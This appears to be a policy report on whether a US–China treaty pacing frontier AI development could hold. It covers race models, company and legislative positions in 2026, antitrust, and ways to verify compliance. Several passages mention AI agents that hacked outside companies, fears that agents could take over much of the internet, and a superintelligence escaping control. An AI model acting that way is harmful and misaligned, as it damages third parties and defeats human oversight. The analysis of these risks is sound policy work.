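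A treaty limiting AI would restrict a technology that might shift power between rivals, which helps as long as everyone keeps the treaty. The danger comes when one side could leave. The MIRI draft therefore requires a departing member to disable its large clusters, so that it leaves without the advantage it might have wanted. But if a government expected to refuse to disable them, its promise would be empty, and its rival would know that.

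### What the formal models of AI races assume and find

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, and if it fails there is a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival succeeds, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

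Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams when capability also ranges from 0 to 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With five fully hostile teams and no information, the figure is 80%. In this model, adding competitors usually increases the danger, and more enmity either increases it or has no effect. Surprisingly, teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that learns it is about as capable as a rival has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

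This would be a problem for a treaty based on openness, but it depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck play a part, and adds a number for how decisive a small lead is. When that number is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning, and when it is 50, the same lead gives over 99%. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Openness makes states race less hard if they discover they are far apart, but cut corners if they discover they are close. Unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is stronger, so states are safer when they all know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

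*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when a country that is behind will risk using a dangerous technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country behind is not very capable, it holds off unless it catches up. A capable laggard that badly wants to stop its rival from winning is more willing to take the risk. A slightly larger American lead might therefore increase the danger, depending on how hostile the United States and its rival are to each other.

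In these models, states choose how carefully to build, but they cannot agree to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies that choice using two firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the most capable model is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a trust dilemma, and at high levels racing is no longer stable. Two tied firms would both be better off pacing once the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the extra yearly growth in profits from racing, so if racing adds 20 percentage points of growth, the threshold is roughly 20% a year. The threshold is this high because the firms count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would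 restrain themselves sooner if they counted the harm to society.

They also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They model companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China.

We can't use these models to estimate the probability that a treaty would hold, because the mathematicians chose the payoffs and treated each state or company as a single calculating mind without elections, factions or pride. The most credible findings are those that hold under different assumptions. For example, enmity increases the danger in both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Stafford and colleagues' model. If competitors believe that a small lead decides everything, careful development becomes harder and openness can become harmful instead of helpful.

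### The dispute over breakout

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty were fanciful. He reasoned that if both governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also understand how much the winner stood to gain. Any treaty would then be unstable because "'breakout' is too easy" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher). In the terms used above, he expects racing against a restrained rival to be worth 12 or more, and δ to be close to zero. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. But that formula has no term for a shared catastrophe, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition.

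Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premises and argue that they defeat his conclusion. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if governments know this. Suppose both are true:

- A rival would see the project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres before it succeeded. The racing country could avoid this risk only if its rival failed to understand the stakes, if it could keep an enormous project secret, or if the rival still thought it could win. In that last case, victory is far from assured.
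- Only a very sudden leap in capability would be decisive, because rivals could match a gradual one. A sudden leap is also when developers would have least time to learn how to control the system. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control.
- Whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage at home. An American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

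Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma. They assign each side a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraint against a racer. (Their table swaps the last two, but the text makes the order clear.) With those payoffs, a government should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. They infer that verification could suffice even if it were far from perfect.

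But their own example shows how fragile this is. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If Washington considers these outcomes equally bad, it would race unless inspections or diplomacy brought the 20% below 10%.

In the essay, the philosophy teacher works out when one game turns into the other. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0, winning with a controlled system is worth W and losing control is worth −D. Building alone is then better than doing nothing only if the chance of losing control is below W/(W + D). If losing control is as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. As the teacher notes, the threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but that does affect how much the governments need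 to trust each other. Suppose there is a 20% risk of losing control, and it would be nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a government should restrain itself once it is 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing the race is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% confident.

The countries may also be in different positions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and vary how badly the states regard that outcome. Both states pause without needing to trust each other if both fear catastrophe enough, but both race if neither does, especially when they are nearly level. The cases in between include the trust dilemma and a world they call Subversion, in which the leader would rather pause but the laggard takes the opportunity to race. Two of the authors are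 affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, yet they concede that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cooperation becomes possible when a race model includes dangers that build up over time.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is convincing against anyone who thinks superintelligence would be both decisive and sudden. It is weaker against a government that expects AI to bring a large but gradual advantage. They do not argue against the policy of preserving a general technological advantage over China, which they say was the dominant view in American politics in 2024 and need not involve a race to superintelligence. They also expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but this is harder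 than they supposed because companies now build frontier models and sell them to the public.

The danger of war is also less certain than they make it sound. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung oppose racing, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) they doubt that a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a project that still looked harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also cite Fearon, who argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, winning the race would not be decisive, so a treaty would be easier to keep, but governments would also feel less need for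 one.

Aschenbrenner also replies that a government with a healthy lead can use some of it for safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would neither attack nor refuse the terms, and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the current administration would do so.

### How the choice looks from Washington and Beijing

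Mathematically, the outcome depends on what each government believes. In Washington, talk of a decisive race is common. In 2024, a congressional commission proposed a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump says that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that Beijing thinks this way. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who judges that US-associated actors have constructed almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

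There is some evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, who runs the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Wu speaks for a company, not the state, but a government that was racing would have reason to hide it, so public silence doesn't settle the matter. Washington, meanwhile, has at times loosened its chip controls, which it would be unlikely to do if it were sure that a decisive win was near.

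If Beijing doubts that anyone will soon win decisively, its δ is high, which makes an agreement easier to keep. But it also has less to fear from continuing to race. Suppose it values mutual racing at 7, because it expects to catch up, and mutual restraint at only 6, because it would remain behind. Game theorists call it a deadlock when both sides prefer the race, but a treaty fails even if only one does. Inspections would not help, because Beijing would gain nothing by signing.

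Chinese commentary on the September slowdown proposals reads much like this. *Global Times* interviewed several Chinese analysts for *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, called the proposals a way to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". Liang Huaixin, of the University of International Business and Economics, said they reflected a desire to preserve the American advantage and "consolidate technological hegemony". *Global Times* is a Communist Party newspaper and chose whom to quote, so the article shows which interpretation the authorities are happy to see printed, but is weaker evidence of what Xi's advisers think in private.

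There are grounds for the suspicion. As the newspaper noted, Amodei's essay supported both the slowdown and continued export controls on advanced chips, and he wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". Anthropic had also committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Such contracts are compatible with an agreed pace, but they would help a company speed up quickly if the agreement failed. Some Americans doubt the executives' motives too. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", though his complaint was that leading companies would shut out competitors.

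American sceptics fear the opposite, that China would use a pause to catch up or would cheat. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Both fears can be reasonable because they concern different treaties. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety and waits, while the firm behind keeps racing until it draws level. That arrangement could appeal to Beijing, but it would require Washington to give up its lead.

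Misjudging a rival's intentions can be enough to start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may start racing if the American story about China becomes widely believed.

If a deal is worth too little to Beijing, Washington could add something to it. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that needs no outside enforcer, in which the country behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Chip controls are Beijing's chief grievance, so looser controls are the obvious offer, but Bessent has kept them out of the talks. Loosening them would also be risky, because the same chips would help China break out of the deal later. Sharing medical or energy technology would be less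 risky, but it would do less to answer the complaint that a slowdown keeps China behind in AI.

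## Check what companies and domestic politics allow

A government that wanted an AI treaty would still have to get it past the companies that build frontier AI, and a US president would probably need Congress as well. During 2026 the heads of most leading American AI companies began saying that development should slow down, but most of their offers depended on rivals or governments acting too.

### What companies would lose, and what a treaty could spare them

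A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals with better models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

A treaty could give them that assurance, because it would bind all of them at once. Similarly, DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, resisted American limits for years but supported international ones in 1986, when it expected regulation anyway and was developing substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the following year. AI companies have no substitute, but under a speed limit they could keep selling the models they already have.

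A treaty would not protect them from disappointed investors, though. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). People buy such shares for growth. AI stocks fell in September after the executives called for a slowdown, as Martin notes. But on 30 November, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced a training delay of at least six weeks. Investors evidently don't punish every delay, but six weeks is a tiny fraction of what most treaty proposals would require.

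The money already invested in data centres makes this a national problem. Martin cites a projection that AI investment will reach as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that companies tied to AI make up about 40% of the stock market's value, and that a third of American wealth is in the same shares. "Tied to AI" is a loose category, but a president who agreed to limits would worry about voters' pensions as well as a few companies' profits. The economic effect would also depend on the type of agreement. Under a speed limit, data centres could still earn money by running existing models, while a halt would remove the main reason for building more of them.

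Companies also spend money on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in early 2026. The industry therefore doesn't lobby as a bloc, and even OpenAI's public statements conflict with its president's donations. A limit on computing would directly hurt Nvidia, which sells the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was on stage when Trump telephoned to say that nothing Amodei had written would "stop our progress", as Forlini reported.

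Companies that want to avoid limits often argue that China would win. This is a good argument against slowing down unilaterally, but it is a weak objection to a treaty that binds China unless one also believes that China would refuse to sign or would cheat.

### How the executives changed their position in 2026

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, more for its remedies than for its warnings, and those remedies did not include a general slowdown. Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple, and that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on because nobody could enforce an agreement against them.

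On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios. It disclosed at the same time that its Claude models now wrote more than 80% of its code. Amodei was more cautious in an essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He asked for mandatory tests and wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases, modelled on aviation regulation, but left tougher measures for later.

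The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had hacked outside companies. Its 1,224 signatories, all staff at frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) named Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao as signatories. By one count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Staff of Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, were notably absent.

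OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, thought the text was far too soft about the danger. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, agreed that it was soft but thought its vagueness had allowed so many senior people to sign.

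On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California went further, calling on the companies to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves and let third parties verify it. They said governments were likely to be too slow (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026).

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the OpenAI incident could take over much of the internet. He also argued that a pause in 2023 would have been wasted, because researchers could not have learned much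 about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then.

Within a day, the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI business and Musk's company agreed with him, as Martin recounts. Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Agreeing required little of the executives. The table separates what each group committed to do on its own from what it made conditional.

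| Who and when | What they would do alone | What depends on rivals or governments |
|---|---|---|
| Petition signatories, July | Nothing | Tools for pacing AI, built internationally with US government support |
| Anthropic, September | Let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's | Shared limits on the rate of progress in democracies; agreements with China, up to a speed limit |
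| OpenAI, September | Admit such evaluators too; work on safety without waiting for new laws; postpone its share offering beyond 2026 | National safety rules; an international approach to deciding when AI should slow or stop |
| Anthropic, November | Delay training its next model by at least six weeks; wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days; outside testers with the power to block training and release |

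Musk endorsed a slowdown, but that does not commit his company to anything. OpenAI had paused some of its training after the July incident, so a company will sometimes do so without waiting for others when its own systems have just failed.

Amodei's view has changed, but less than the headlines suggest. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". None of the companies in the table has asked for anything like MIRI's halt. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach with China would be a ban on narrow uses of AI such as making biological weapons, followed by common testing. He thinks a speed limit on self-improving AI would be the hardest.

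Amodei's September plan also faces the problem he raised in January. He hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research, but he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If only the democracies slowed down, a delay that long would use up the whole lead. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China, mainly chip controls, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. His reply supports a delay of a few months better than one of two years.

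### What the companies have done since

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord recommends something like Amodei's outside evaluators but leaves the companies free to go as fast as they like.

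Anthropic has since given the evaluators access. On 30 November it announced that it would not begin the main training of its next model until at least January. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved, and will not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improve (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Anthropic describes all this as an experiment that it may change.

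The waiting period roughly indicates how much competition constrains Anthropic. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic, acting alone, waits 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long.

### Are they protecting their lead?

Many people doubt the executives' motives. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's essay was an attempt to "hang on to a vanishing market lead" as Chinese models catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slower one, and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering. He also criticised Amodei's comparison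 of the evaluators with bank supervisors. Banks obey supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't, but a company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can ask them to leave.

Some evidence counts against the purely cynical reading. A company that holds back new models gives up revenue, and many of the staff who signed the petition presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would restrict Anthropic first and exempt small newcomers. But it would also slow down any company about to overtake Anthropic, and the measures Anthropic has taken by itself are small compared with an $81 billion share offering. Its motives are probably mixed, but the proposed rules would bind Anthropic itself, which should matter more to a negotiator.

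Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Anthropic on different grounds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic says it stays near the front to pull other companies towards better safety practices, but Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, it has sped up the race with too little safety benefit.

### Competition law

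The agreement that the state legislators asked for might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals plainly agree to restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. Safety is a weak defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had justified its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. Customers who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their losses.

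By 21 September, subscribers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI down (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted that companies asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time were sincere (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). From the political left, Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

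The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Rivals can generally share research on preventing misuse or develop common tests, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. Agreements on how fast to improve their products carry the most legal risk, and those are the agreements that would slow the race. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether the law should treat even these agreements as ordinary safety cooperation.

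Competition law does not prevent a treaty. Companies that obey a limit set by governments are not conspiring with each other, and American law lets rivals lobby together for such a limit. The law mainly makes it harder for American companies to try a slowdown among themselves first. Such a trial could have tested verification methods and shown Beijing that the offer was serious.

### Ratifying a treaty in Washington

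A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US senators present, so 34 can block one if all 100 vote. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both parties. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, but in 1999 only 48 senators voted for the nuclear test ban treaty.

A president can avoid this vote with an executive agreement. An agreement that rests on the president's own powers is quick, but it can't override a statute and would not by itself give the government authority to stop a private company's training run. Congress can instead approve the agreement by ordinary legislation, which can also create the powers to enforce it. This needs only a majority in each house, although in practice most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. President Richard Nixon used this route in 1972 for a five-year limit on nuclear missiles. A 1961 law requires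 either a treaty or legislation before the United States agrees to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way, but lawyers could dispute whether a frontier model is an armament.

Executive agreements are easy to undo. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again. Senate approval gives limited protection, because presidents have also withdrawn from approved treaties on their own authority, as George W. Bush did in 2002 from a treaty limiting missile defences. Legislation lasts longer because a new president cannot cancel it alone. China would have less reason to keep a deal that it expected the next president to abandon in 2029.

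### How Beijing decides

Fewer people in China could block a treaty. Xi and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, settle the most important questions, and party commissions coordinate the ministries. The foreign ministry negotiates, but other agencies oversee industry and approve AI services for public use, and each has its own priorities. The legislature's standing committee formally ratifies treaties and can be expected to approve what the leadership sends it.

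Chinese companies can lobby, but they have little power to resist a decision by the country's leaders. In November 2020, regulators stopped a record share offering by Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to start. Competition between companies is therefore a weaker obstacle in China than in the United States, and Xi's view of AI matters much more.

Outsiders have to infer that view. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030. A limit on the most powerful models would not necessarily interfere with that goal, which concerns the use of AI throughout the economy. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and will not let the United States set his pace. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm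 DGA said that Xi wants a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models, but that the two countries had yet to agree even on which models to test and how. Both could be right, since a leader can want safer models without accepting a limit that keeps his country behind.

### What voters want

In polls, most Americans favour caution on AI. When Gallup asked 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 to choose between two priorities, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

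These answers are weaker evidence for a treaty than they look. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and its 64% includes both people who would accept a safe system and people who would accept none. Both surveys measured attitudes to American rules, so they don't show how many people would still favour a slowdown if they doubted that China would comply. Both also predate the incidents of July 2026, which may have hardened opinion.

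Even solid public support may have little effect on Washington. Most people who favour slower AI choose a candidate for other reasons, such as prices or immigration, while companies and investors care a lot about AI rules and spend money to influence them. Trump cannot run for president again, and 34 senators can stop a treaty however popular it is nationally. Supporters of regulation have had more success in the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI safety laws, but the Constitution forbids states to make treaties.

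## Check whether cheating could be detected

Even if both governments wanted a treaty and could get it past their companies and legislatures, each would still need a good enough chance of catching the other cheating to deter it. The inspections this requires might expose secrets that neither wants to share.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Arms races leave both sides poorer, and a state can usually prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival look. Yet states rarely agree to limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. A deal between them has to meet two requirements:

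- **Transparency:** monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating does not pay.
- **Security:** what the monitors learn must not help their own government so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

Let τ be the chance that monitoring catches cheating in a given period. The transparency requirement sets a minimum for τ, which is higher if the forbidden weapon is quick to build or would greatly change the balance of power. The security requirement sets a maximum, which is lower if other secrets lie close to the weapon. Suppose the monitoring state needs τ to be at least 0.8, but any inspections that raise τ above 0.6 would also show that state where to aim its missiles. Then no value of τ meets both requirements, and a value between the two limits, such as 0.7, fails both.

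A state whose own satellites and spies already provide the minimum monitoring doesn't need inspectors, so the trade-off does not arise. Coe and Vaynman also show that if monitoring revealed only whether states were complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's claim that breakout from an AI treaty would be too easy. A rival that noticed cheating immediately could start racing the same day, leaving the cheater no better off than if nobody had signed.

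Monitoring has often revealed too much. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. To prove that the programmes had ended, it would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that hid the weapons work and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

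Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them, and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how small its military stocks were.

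The Cold War offers a more encouraging example. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At one missile factory, for example, inspectors could use a sensor to tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

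Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, and historians can offer other reasons for each outcome. But the cases differ widely, and the arms races in them account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

### Telling forbidden AI from permitted AI

AI adds another difficulty, because the same chips and often the same models serve both armies and civilians. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 weapons technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more inspectors might learn about other things while checking it.

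| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships: treaties that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear fuel: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and satellites: almost no treaties |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". The one treaty they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspection system. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and recommend that governments try to regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess. They admit a drawback, which is that others can respond only after the damage is done.

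Their pessimism is justified for a treaty that bans military AI and permits civilian AI, since inspectors would have to study the inner workings of both. It is less justified for a limit on all large training runs, because inspectors would not need to know what a run was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the interwar years, a ban on making any motor vehicles. It would have been easier to verify than a ban on military vehicles alone, but the economy would have lost its cars and lorries. MIRI's halt would likewise be easier to verify because it would sacrifice so much civilian use.

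Even a halt would leave the problem of integration, because a data centre may contain a company's model weights, the methods behind its lead, its customers' data and perhaps work for the armed forces. Plan A's rule of total research transparency would meet the transparency requirement, but a government that sees its companies' methods as its main advantage over a rival may conclude that the deal fails the security requirement. The United States and China could also easily disagree about how much inspection to allow, because without inspectors, outsiders can learn more about an open society than a closed one. During the Cold War, the United States generally wanted more inspection than the Soviet Union did.

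The two studies give different reasons why the superpowers could agree to limit missiles in 1972, without inspectors, after failing in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between military and civilian rockets. Military missiles had moved into underground silos, while civilian rockets had grown larger and stayed on well-known launch pads. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make an AI treaty easier to verify by making permitted equipment physically different from banned equipment. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI survey by Scher and Thiergart (2024), suggests developing chips that can run finished models but not train new ones.

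### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four claims that a government would have to prove:

1. It used its declared chips in the way it reported.
2. Those uses obeyed the rules.
3. Its declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. It has no large hidden clusters.

A cheater will look for the weakest of the four checks, so perfect monitoring of known data centres achieves little if large ones can stay hidden. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. The other three layers, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with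 staff, and national intelligence. The table adds the supporting methods and shows how ready each was in late 2026.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory | New chips that go to undeclared sites | Chips sold earlier, smuggled chips | Production figures, customers | Possible now with inspectors |
| Searching for data centres | Large sites | Small, buried or disguised sites | Locations | In use |
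| Power sensors | Training disguised as permitted work | Anything on chips without a sensor | Patterns of activity | Early laboratory tests |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Work that sends little data between machines | Models and data in transit | Pilots |
| Security features in chips | Almost everything a chip computes | Activity on hacked or older chips | Models and code, if the protection fails | On sale, but too easy to hack |
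| Repeating parts of a training run | False reports | Runs that nobody declared | Models, data and methods | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Inspectors on site | Missing or added chips | What the chips compute | Whatever is visible in the building | Possible now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Violations that many people know about | Small, loyal teams | Whatever people reveal | Possible now, reliability unknown |

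### Counting chips and finding data centres

Very few companies can make frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging to a monitored data centre. If they could not trace a factory's output, they could demand that the factory stop production. Chinese factories also make AI chips, though far fewer, so Beijing would have to let inspectors into those too.

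Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with legal powers would find many more.

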